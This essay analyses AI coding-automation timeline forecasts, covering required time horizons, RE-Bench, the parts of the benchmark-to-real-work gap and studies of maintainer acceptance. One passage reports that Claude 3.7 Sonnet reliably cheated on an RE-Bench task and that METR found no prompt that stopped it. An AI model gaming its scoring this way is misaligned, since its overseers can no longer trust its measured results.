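Raising the required horizon is the right correction if whatever makes long tasks easy also makes poor feedback and messy codebases easy to handle. That may be the case, since an AI that had learned to notice its own mistakes over a ten-year task might need little extra practice to work without tests. The correction should then shrink when horizon doublings speed up. But if an AI can become very good at long tasks with clear scores while learning little about work without them, progress on the missing difficulty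 follows a separate schedule, and only a separate gap gives the right answer. The abilities that make long tasks easy seem unlikely to remove every difficulty METR's tasks omit, so a model with steep growth and no gap will probably give dates that are too early.

### Lifland's preference for gaps, and his return to the horizon

In his May 2025 update to the forecast, Lifland put significantly more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model because he thought it useful to model the gaps explicitly instead of adjusting the required horizon for them. He didn't argue the point at length, but the arithmetic supports him, since a gap keeps its size when the trend steepens. Each gap also has a name and a milestone, so another forecaster can accept his allowance for large codebases and reject the one for poor feedback, which isn't possible when a single figure of 10 years covers both.

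Adding separate gaps requires more guesses. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for time horizons and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they say they estimated much less rigorously. They also needed a final allowance for difficulties they hadn't thought of. Using a long required horizon instead hides such guesses in one number, which is no more reliable but is easier to vary.

In the AI Futures Model, Lifland went back to a long horizon, with a median requirement for an Automated Coder of about 125 work-years when the model came out. That is 12.5 times his earlier figure, for a milestone that doesn't require the AI to be nearly as fast or cheap. The number is again meant to make up for what METR's tasks leave out. One reader defended it in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) as a way to cover tacit knowledge, which is what experienced staff know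 about their work but haven't written down. One of the developers called the figure "maybe reasonable", and it is hard to be more confident about a task that would occupy three people for their entire careers.

METR's Thomas Kwa called required horizons of both 125 years and Kokotajlo's three years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. (Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them.) Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long and said this was a big part of why he had set his own requirement lower, though he wanted to think about it more.

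Kwa's standard is easier to meet than the model's, because coding can stop being the bottleneck while a company still needs some human programmers, whereas an Automated Coder has to replace all of them. His objection is therefore strongest for readers who care about when research speeds up, and weaker as a criticism of the requirement for the milestone as the developers define it. Even so, 125 years is hard to defend as a literal description of what a coding team does. It makes more sense as a gap that Lifland has expressed in years of horizon. Expressing the gap this way makes the requirement look much more cautious than it is. The table shows that moving from 10 years to 125 adds 16 months under exponential growth but less than 3 months if each doubling is 10% faster.

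Kokotajlo has sounded unsure what time horizon to require. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might be enough, or whether AI would need a horizon of 100 years. In April 2026 he cut his requirement from three years to one. Lifland told Filan that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI has to be to automate coding. He considered this one of the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons, the other being the difficulty of setting the trend's shape.

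The limitations interact. A required horizon of 125 years is seven doublings longer than one of a year. In the worked example, those doublings take about 31 months if growth is exponential and about 6 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

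## The parts of the gap and how their sizes were estimated

The optional gap in the AI Futures Model isn't divided into parts, so the fullest published breakdown is still the one in the older benchmarks-and-gaps model. There, Lifland and Jurkovic identified seven parts of the progress needed after AI does well on a benchmark. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that took part in the project, estimated the same seven parts and gave higher figures than they did for all but one.

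### RE-Bench as the starting point

The model's count begins when AI saturates RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended tasks, such as fine-tuning the early language model GPT-2 or speeding up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip). Each task comes with working code and a scoring function. This starting code scores 0, and the human experts' reference solution scores 1. METR's human testers had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

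Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks. They dropped one because an AI could do well on it by luck, and another because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR hadn't found a prompt that stopped it. They defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on the remaining five. The estimated ceilings of all seven tasks average 1.67, but they set the target a little lower to make sure an AI could reach it. A score of 1.5 beats about 95% of the human testers' runs. Lifland and Jurkovic think the best human would average about that, since even the best person is weaker on some tasks than others and has unlucky runs.

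When Lifland and Jurkovic published the forecast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best AI score, roughly 0.6. It reached that score with best-of-K sampling, in which an agent makes K attempts at a task and keeps the one that scores highest. They allow this if the AI costs no more than a human would, because the human testers could also check their scores as they worked. But best-of-K needs a scoring function, which most real projects don't have.

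An AI could saturate RE-Bench and still perform poorly as an employee. Lifland and Jurkovic expected such an AI to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though it might sometimes work for hours with little help. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes RE-Bench's tasks as "clean", with good feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

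Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach 1.5 by fitting a logistic curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026, and they then adjusted that date by judgement. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made a more cautious prediction, a score of 0.73 by January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the seven tasks. The median prediction in an AI Digest survey of 421 people was 1.1. Kokotajlo and his colleague Thomas Larsen also took part. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did worst relative to other forecasters on the RE-Bench question, because they had expected faster progress.

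### Milestones that build on one another

Each part's milestone keeps the earlier requirements and adds a new one, so an AI can't reach a later milestone before an earlier one. This means the time between them is never negative, and a forecaster can estimate one step at a time. METR had already listed four differences between RE-Bench and real research. Lifland and Jurkovic added specialisation, cost and speed, and an allowance for anything they had missed.

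The table gives the medians in months of progress at the 2024 rate, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| Part | What the milestone adds | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
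| Feedback loops | No tests, and only a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose codebases connect | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The exact projects AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
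| Other gaps | Everything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

The first row covers growth in the time horizon up to the required starting level. The other six rows make up the gap itself.

The size of each part depends on the order of the milestones. The six months that Lifland allows for feedback loops cover only what an AI still has to learn once it can do month-long projects in very large codebases. If the feedback-loop milestone came first, its part would be much larger and some of the others would be smaller. So a forecaster who starts from a different benchmark, or wants only some of the parts, can't copy the numbers unchanged.

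Lifland and Jurkovic represent each of the last six parts with a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends:

median = √(lower end × upper end)

A forecaster who lowers the bottom of the interval because a step might be very easy also lowers the median. This has a large effect on some estimates.

### From a few hours to a month

Lifland estimates that an AI that saturates RE-Bench has an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours, although people get eight hours for each task. He guesses that such an AI would match the best human on about 60% of eight-hour tasks. The share is above half because the AI's skills are uneven and its scores have more room to fall below 1.5 than to rise above it, so it has to win more than half the time to average 1.5. METR found that raising the success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by a factor of five. For the step from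 60% to 80%, Lifland guesses a factor of about 3.5, and METR's logistic curve gives a similar factor of 3.1.

His interval for the horizon at saturation runs from 30 minutes to 15 hours, with a median of 2.7 hours. The median starting requirement is about 89 hours, so the horizon must double about five times. Lifland and Jurkovic's median for the doubling time at saturation is three months, so five doublings would take 15 months. Their simulation, which varies all these inputs and the shape of the trend, gives medians of 18 months for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic.

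The doubling time has the weakest support. Lifland and Jurkovic started from their March 2025 estimate of 4.5 months and lowered it for two reasons. First, doublings might have sped up by the time AI saturates RE-Bench. Second, an extended version of METR's suite would probably have worse feedback than the milestone, which still provides tests. AI should therefore reach the milestone sooner than METR's trend implies. They combined these adjustments intuitively. At 4.5 months per doubling, the same five doublings would take about 23 months.

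### The conflict with METR's trend

A computational physicist who went through the model's code objected that the RE-Bench step conflicts with the horizon trend. By Lifland's numbers, RE-Bench saturation was about 1.8 years away. If the horizon is 2.7 hours at saturation and has been doubling every three months, it must have been about one minute in the spring of 2025, but METR had measured 15 minutes. To get from 15 minutes to 2.7 hours in 1.8 years, the horizon would have to double about every six months until saturation and then suddenly start doubling every three months.

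Part of the conflict comes from different units. METR's 15 minutes are in its testers' time, but the 2.7 hours are in top experts' time. Lifland and his colleagues estimate the difference at perhaps a factor of five. In testers' time, the one minute becomes five or six, which is closer to 15 but still too low. They accept that the fit remains poor when growth is exponential.

The physicist also noticed that the model uses the shorter doubling time in every run, even those where doublings aren't supposed to speed up. Lifland's group agreed that this wasn't ideal. They had been trying to cover both kinds of growth with one estimate.

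Another complaint was that the simulation doesn't use the logistic curve, but draws its saturation dates from the forecasters' own intervals. When the physicist fitted the curve without assuming a ceiling, it levelled off close to existing AI scores. Lifland saw nothing wrong with adjusting a fit by judgement, and he thought a ceiling of about 0.5 made no sense when the reference solutions already scored 1. The later score of 1.13 confirmed that he was right about the ceiling.

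But Lifland's group largely conceded that the model didn't need RE-Bench. The step was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper, and they had been short of time. The AI Futures Model doesn't include this step. Starting from the current horizon would have been better, because forecasters wouldn't have had to guess the horizon and its doubling time at an unknown future date. The concession doesn't affect the last six parts much, since they begin once AI reaches the required horizon, however it gets there.

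### Larger codebases

The first milestone requires the AI to change at most 10,000 lines of code in files totalling 20,000 lines, while the second requires it to change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000.

Those smaller figures come from METR's tasks. Saturating RE-Bench takes a median of about 250 changed lines in files totalling 500 lines, and METR's other eight-hour tasks are similar. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from a very rough analysis that both numbers grow in proportion to task length. A work-month is 20 times as long as eight hours, so it would involve 5,000 changed lines in files totalling 10,000. The milestone's figures are twice as large, which amounts to one extra doubling. The files are small because METR's tasks need little context, whereas an engineer at a company usually changes a small part of a much larger codebase.

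The second milestone therefore doubles the number of changed lines and makes the files 25 times as large. Lifland thinks the changed lines matter more, so he counts the two together as a fourfold increase, or two doublings. He assumes each doubling will take three months by then, for a total of six months. He halves this to three months because the amount of code an AI can handle should grow faster when nothing else about the tasks is getting harder. He gets his interval by dividing and multiplying the result by six. Jurkovic uses the same reasoning.

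A different weighting wouldn't change the estimate much. If changed lines and file size counted equally, the increase would be sevenfold and the gap a little over four months. The three-month doubling time is more doubtful, because it conflicts with the model's superexponential runs. If doublings take three months at saturation and each takes 10% less time than the last, they take less than two months by the time AI reaches the first milestone. Lifland's method would then give a gap of under two months. When the physicist raised a version of this objection, Lifland's group said the objection might be right. All these figures are well within Lifland's interval of half a month to 18 months.

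FutureSearch's estimate of 11 months reflects doubts about the whole extrapolation. Dan Schwarz, one of its forecasters, argues that a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase is qualitatively different from a small change, and that nothing in the data is similar enough to extrapolate from with much confidence. AI companies might need new training methods and synthetic examples of good large changes, which could take a long time to get working. FutureSearch also points out that we don't know how much harder it is for AI to find and fix bugs in a large codebase than to write new code.

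FutureSearch mentions a codebase of 100,000 lines in its written reasoning, and so does Lifland in his reasoning about parallel projects. The milestone may have been raised to 500,000 lines after they made their estimates, in which case FutureSearch's figure is probably too low.

### Working without tests

The third milestone replaces the tests and clear instructions with a vague description of what a project should deliver.

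Lifland saw reasons to expect either a small or a large gap between checkable tasks and vaguer ones. An AI that can do difficult month-long projects has probably had to handle many vague subtasks, so the extra step might be small. But AI had repeatedly improved faster on easily scored benchmarks than he and others expected, while affecting real work less than they expected. AI might keep getting better at checkable tasks by trying many things and seeing what works, without learning the kind of reasoning that vaguer tasks need.

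He built his estimate from three ranges:

- Making up for the loss of best-of-K and other intermediate feedback takes 1 to 18 months of progress.
- That loss is only 5–50% of the difference between RE-Bench and work that is very hard to evaluate, so he multiplies by 2 to 20.
- AI will already have covered 50–90% of the distance, because large coding projects involve plenty of poor feedback. That leaves 10–50% of it.

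Taking the geometric mean of each range gives

√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 20) × √(0.1 × 0.5) = 4.2 × 6.3 × 0.22 ≈ 6 months

Lifland's published reasoning lists a multiplier of 2 to 10, but the 10 must be a mistake, because 5% corresponds to a multiplier of 20. With an upper end of 20, the three ranges combine to give exactly his median of 6 months and his interval of 0.8 to 45 months, whereas an upper end of 10 would give a median of about 4 months.

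Only the first range is based on data, which show how much RE-Bench scores drop without best-of-K. The third range, which matters most, is a guess. Without it, Lifland's numbers would give a gap of 27 months.

Jurkovic also started from best-of-K. He estimates that it is worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench scores and makes up about a third of the feedback gap, which puts the full gap at 12 to 24 months. He expects AI to have closed about half of that gap by the time it can do very long projects in large codebases, which leaves 6 to 12 months.

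He then compared this with METR's results on messier and less messy tasks. He took the best success rate any model had achieved on the messier tasks and checked how much earlier a model had passed that rate on the less messy ones. For tasks of less than an hour, the best rate on the messier ones was about 60%, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on the less messy ones in November 2023, 15 months earlier. For tasks of more than an hour, the best rate on the messier ones was about 10%, which OpenAI's o1 reached in December 2024. GPT-4o had passed that rate on the less messy ones in May 2024, 7 months earlier. Jurkovic considers the longer tasks more representative of the work at this milestone.

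Of the forecast's estimates, the two lags come closest to measuring the feedback gap directly, but each depends on a single pair of models. The 7-month lag is for a success rate of 10%, while the milestone requires 80%. Messiness is also only loosely related to missing feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic didn't have time to explore using METR's idea of messiness for this milestone, but they recommend that future versions do so.

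Jurkovic's median is 3 months, lower than any of the figures he derived, largely because he used a lognormal distribution. He thought that training on easily scored tasks might generalise well to other work, so he extended his interval down to half a month. With an upper end of 18 months, the median has to be the geometric mean of the two ends, √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months. With a lower end of two months, it would have been 6 months. It is reasonable to allow for an easy transition, but doing so shouldn't halve the central estimate.

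FutureSearch's median is 18.3 months. Schwarz calls this the biggest crux between the two groups. AI companies currently train their systems on feedback from human raters, models that imitate human raters, or automatic tests, and this feedback becomes harder to get as projects become longer and vaguer. Schwarz doubts that methods like best-of-K will help much, or that learning to do longer tasks will solve most of the problem.

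Agents' behaviour on RE-Bench partly supports this. They called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts called it 3.4 times. A substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting initial parameters, which works only if something scores each attempt. FutureSearch allows that AI may no longer depend so heavily on the score by the third milestone. But real projects have goals set by dozens of people, whose preferences change and often aren't written down. To make good trade-offs between them, an AI would need a memory and an understanding of what the organisation wants.

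Schwarz also offers a rough intuition that if a software task takes a person six months, a company would probably need at least about six months to develop an AI that can do it, because people would need that long to produce examples or check the AI's work. This is weaker than the evidence from RE-Bench, because a company could have people work on many six-month projects at once, start before its AI reached the earlier milestones, or use records of finished projects. Even if none of that worked, the argument would give a minimum of six months, which is Lifland's median.

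Lifland and FutureSearch disagree mainly about how much an AI will already have learned from the earlier milestones. Lifland's central estimate is that it will have covered 78% of the distance, which reduces his 27 months to 6. If the 27 months are right, FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months implies that the AI will have covered only about a third. Neither has an AI that has reached the second milestone, so they can't measure how well one does without tests.

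FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months may also have influenced the simulation less than it seems to, because the geometric mean of its interval is only about 10 months. If Lifland and Jurkovic's rule for the median also applied to FutureSearch's intervals, the simulation used a gap only four months longer than Lifland's.

### Parallel projects and specialisation

These two parts are small, and their estimated sizes are based almost entirely on intuition. For parallel projects, the AI has to work across several connected codebases, such as a large training pipeline, an experiment pipeline and a data analysis pipeline. Lifland's best guess is that an AI that can do long tasks in large codebases already has most of the necessary skills. Jurkovic gives almost the same figure, without separate reasoning. FutureSearch adds that learning to work without tests should help with projects that interact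 in complicated ways.

For specialisation, the AI has to work on the exact projects an AI company pursues. Lifland estimated 1.7 months because this step felt "a little harder than parallel projects". Jurkovic's estimate of 0.4 months is the lowest in the table. He thinks that fine-tuning a model for a company's internal tasks is easy, and that a model that does badly on them mostly lacks general ability. He also expects AI to be at its best on work relevant to AI research. FutureSearch agrees that this step should be fairly easy, given general progress and the earlier milestones.

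The estimates are small partly because these steps come late. An AI that had only saturated RE-Bench would have much more to learn about a company's own codebase than Jurkovic's estimate of 0.4 months implies. But even if all three forecasters' estimates for these steps were off by a factor of three, the error would be smaller than their disagreement over feedback loops.

### Cost and speed

By this stage an AI can do all the work in the earlier milestones at a human's cost and speed. To become a superhuman coder, it still needs a thirtyfold increase in headcount and speed. The forecasters had price data for this part of the gap.

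Lifland began with Epoch AI's figures for the price per token (a token is a word or part of one) of a given level of benchmark performance. This price had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. For trends starting in January 2024, the median was 200. On RE-Bench, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the older one at about a tenth of the cost after four months, a rate of 1,000-fold a year. Later data suggested this improvement was unusually large, so he discounted it.

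He concluded that costs would fall by a factor of 10 to 10,000 a year, so a thirtyfold reduction would take 0.35 to 1.5 years. He widened this range to 0.1 to 4 years, first to account for uncertainty about speed and then to add an extra margin. The widened range has a median of 6.9 months.

A December 2025 correction identified a mistake in how Lifland combined cost and speed. If an AI needs only a thirtieth of the tokens for a task, the task costs a thirtieth as much and takes a thirtieth of the time. Lifland had treated this as meeting both requirements. But each running agent still takes up as much computing capacity as before, so the company gets faster agents without being able to run more of them at once.

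The corrected calculation converts speed and copies into a common unit, the equivalent number of agents working in parallel at normal speed. It assumes that an agent's speed counts squared, so one that works twice as fast is worth four. A superhuman coder then requires an increase of

30 × 30² = 27,000

On RE-Bench, agents became about 10 times as fast in four months, with no extra copies. That is a factor of 100 every four months, or a million a year:

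log 27,000 / log 1,000,000 = 0.74 years

In the Epoch data, the price per token falls by a factor of 30 in nine months, and tokens are generated twice as fast. Because each agent then uses tokens twice as fast, the company can run only 15 times as many agents on the same budget. The increase is 15 × 2² = 60 every nine months. At that rate, a 27,000-fold increase takes 1.87 years.

These figures come to about 9 and 22 months. Their geometric mean is 14 months, twice Lifland's original median and almost the same as FutureSearch's 13.5. The mistake may have caused most of the disagreement between Lifland and FutureSearch on this part of the gap.

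FutureSearch considered several cases. If the AI has to become 30 times cheaper but needs no separate progress on speed, that takes about 10.5 months at Epoch's median rate of a factor of 50 a year. If it has to become both 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster, a combined factor of 900, that takes about three years at a factor of 10 a year. If it starts at human cost but is already five times as fast, the remaining factor is 6 × 30 = 180, which takes a little over two years at the same rate. Schwarz says FutureSearch expects prices to fall by closer to a factor of 10 a year than Epoch's 50. At a factor of 10, even the thirtyfold price reduction takes almost 18 months, so FutureSearch's median of 13.5 months looks optimistic on its own assumptions.

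Jurkovic also found that costs fall about tenfold a year, by comparing the prices of models with similar performance. For example, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet about half a year later, at a third of the cost after he adjusted for the extra tokens R1 used. He thinks the first AI that can do the work will need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper. That would take one to two years at that rate, but his median is 6 months. He considers it plausible that developers will never let running costs get far above human wages, in which case the first such AI would be cheap from the start. Here too, the easy case lowers both the median and the bottom of the interval, which is one month.

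### Difficulties that nobody listed

The last part covers unknown unknowns. Lifland allows 5.5 months for them and Jurkovic allows 3, but neither calculated the number. Some allowance is clearly better than none, because their other estimates cover only difficulties they had thought of, and a list of those tends to omit work that is hard to describe as a task. Lifland worries that he underestimates how much such work matters.

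FutureSearch's figure is 14.7 months. The reasoning published with the forecast repeats FutureSearch's text on feedback loops, apparently by mistake, but Schwarz later gave communication between agents as a separate reason. Even for a narrow assignment such as speeding up a kernel, a team of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part, and how to combine the results.

Coordinating a team of agents is a plausible difficulty, since a superhuman coder requires 30 agents for every engineer and RE-Bench tests one agent at a time. But it overlaps with two of the earlier parts, because an AI that can run several connected projects from a vague description has already learned much about setting priorities and dividing up work. FutureSearch allows only 2 months for parallel projects, so it must expect coordination within a team of agents to be much harder than coordination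 between codebases. Unlike the other six parts, this one has no milestone before the superhuman coder itself, so no benchmark could show that an AI had overcome it.

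## Evidence on the size of the gap, and whether it can be forecast

When Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch made their estimates in April 2025, they had very little data on how often an agent's successful benchmark work would be good enough to use. METR and others have since collected more, but none of them set out to measure a gap in effective compute. Forecasters have to convert the results into those terms, and some results can't be converted.

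### Passing the tests and passing review

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent hadn't seen, 38% of the time (±19 points). That pass rate is roughly what one would expect from a model with a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite.

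METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work. Four of the attempts had passed every test, but none of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. METR guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. So an agent that passed the tests had done perhaps two-thirds of the work, though this estimate leaves out the time someone would need to find the problems.

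The two projects have very high standards, and METR used a basic agent that got no reviewer feedback. The result shows a gap between passing tests and being usable, but not how many orders of magnitude the gap spans, because nobody can fit a time horizon to zero successes.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison in March, this time with four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real coding issues with automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without being told which patches came from AI. METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches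 that passed the tests.

The human patches for these issues changed about 17 lines on average, so the difference appears even when the changes are small. METR also converted both success rates into 50% time horizons, using the human times listed in SWE-bench. The last two columns of the table are calculated at 0.75 OOMs per doubling, the rate derived earlier from Lifland's figures.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions | Difference in doublings | Difference in OOMs |
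|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Of the studies so far, this one comes closest to giving a gap in effective compute, which is about 2 OOMs for the newest model it tested. That figure is only approximate, because SWE-bench gives human times as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extrapolate below most of them. If GPT-5's horizon based on maintainers' decisions were 3 minutes instead of 2, its gap would shrink by more than half a doubling.

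The maintainers' strictness may also account for part of the difference. METR describes fitting the horizons to merge decisions and doesn't mention the 68% adjustment there. If it used the raw decisions, maintainers might approve even flawless patches only about two-thirds of the time, and an AI that wrote only flawless patches would have no 80% horizon. The agents also had no chance to respond to a review, as a human contributor would. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

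However, the maintainers judged short issues with clear descriptions. An AI that satisfied the maintainers would still have to handle month-long projects, vague goals and the other difficulties on Lifland and Jurkovic's list. The 2 OOMs are therefore an uncertain estimate of one part of the gap.

### People working with agents

In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). In February, METR (2026) published the results of a follow-up that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted over 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR again decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers were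 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR thinks these figures are probably a lower bound. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

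Neither trial measures the gap in OOMs, because the developers did whatever the AI couldn't. A small speedup could mean that the AI did little of the work, or that it did most of the work and the developers spent the time saved checking it. The first trial does show that a model can have a long benchmark horizon and still not benefit a skilled user. METR had measured a horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and many of the trial's tasks took people about that long.

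Company records cover longer periods and more people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2.

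Not all of that increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with colleagues' output in the same months, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain wasn't statistically significant. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows over time.

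The company also changed how it checked code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that developers later reverted stayed flat, which is some evidence against a collapse in quality but doesn't show that METR's maintainers were too strict. Developers at the company could correct an agent's work before submitting it, and pull requests merged in 2026 had often received less human review than those merged in 2024. He and colleagues didn't measure the value of the added code.

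They found that AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. This fits Lifland and Jurkovic's view that large codebases are a separate part of the gap, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

To convert the productivity gain into effective compute, a forecaster needs to know how much of it came from better models and how much from practice. He and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking for jumps in output after three model releases. An invented release in August 2025, added as a check, appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the study can't show how much a given improvement in models adds to output.

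A large increase in code output can correspond to a much smaller increase in research speed. METR (2026) modelled this for Anthropic, where contributors' average code output had risen eightfold. In the simplest version of the model, an eightfold increase multiplies researchers' overall productivity by 8^β, where β is the share of their time spent coding. If that share were half, they would be about 2.8 times as productive.

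OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents doing the kind of work that timeline models cover. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

Frequent interventions mean that OpenAI's agents weren't yet Automated Coders. But a count of interventions doesn't separate one-line corrections from cases where the agent would have failed without help. It also doesn't show how quickly interventions become rarer as effective compute grows, which a forecaster would need to know to estimate how far away an unaided agent is.

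Epoch AI studied what people and agents produce together in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three frontier models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes came to more than 24 hours of such work. These changes were good enough for the project to merge, unlike many of the patches in METR's study, but the result is little evidence of what the agents could have done without the contributor.

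### An estimate of 3.6 doublings

OpenAI's data also allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026, reads one of the company's charts as showing an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on real research tasks. The best 80% horizon on METR's suite in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, or 186 minutes. The difference is

log₂(186/15) = log₂ 12.4 ≈ 3.6 doublings

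At 0.75 OOMs per doubling, that is 2.7 OOMs of effective compute.

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, and these rates give almost the same figure. Assuming each rate applies to the geometric middle of its range, fitting METR's logistic curve to the two points gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon on METR's suite is at least 16 hours, a difference of nearly three doublings or more. The success rates may come from the same records as Naam's chart, so they are a check on his reading and not independent evidence of a gap.

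The two horizons are not directly comparable, and the differences could change the answer a lot. One difference is that METR's figure is for the best model it had tested, while OpenAI's researchers were using various models between January and July. Some of the 3.6 doublings may reflect their use of weaker models.

The tasks also differ, because OpenAI's researchers have been handing over longer and higher-level work as agents improve, while METR gives every agent the same tasks. A researcher who expects to be able to step in may also delegate a vague task that they would not give to an agent working alone.

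METR and OpenAI measure success differently. METR scores most tasks automatically. OpenAI uses a classifier to judge whether an agent did what a researcher asked, and leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. If Naam's chart includes tasks that succeeded with human help, the horizon for unaided work would be shorter than 15 minutes and the gap larger.

The human completion times may matter most. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that METR's testers take perhaps five times as long as top experts would. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to an expert's time, METR's 186 minutes should become about 37. The gap would then be only 1.3 doublings, or 1 OOM.

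The conversion into OOMs also depends on when AI crosses the gap. If f is 0.9 and AI crosses the gap after another nine doublings, the 3.6 doublings would require about 0.9 OOMs instead of 2.7. This assumes that horizon growth speeds up on real work as it does on METR's tasks, and forecasters who add a separate gap usually doubt that assumption.

A range of 1 to 3 OOMs is a reasonable starting point for the gap in today's models, but it is not a measurement. The gap for an Automated Coder could lie outside that range, because it depends on what the remaining coding work requires and on whether the gap grows or shrinks before an Automated Coder is developed.

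Even with a gap of this size, AI could already be speeding up research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's view that AI can automate only short pieces of research with METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Both could be right, since an agent that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher many hours.

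### Whether the gap will grow or shrink

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. One critic of the benchmarks-and-gaps approach argues that benchmark trends can't settle it, because they are a biased sample of progress. Once a skill can be measured, AI companies can train for it and quickly see what works. The skills that end up in the gap are those nobody can measure well, so they don't get this attention and should improve more slowly than benchmark scores.

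The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would have beaten them in a coding competition but couldn't do their job for even an hour. They struggled to say what the model lacked, and suggested words like "taste" and "agency". If they could have described the missing skill precisely, someone could have built a benchmark for it.

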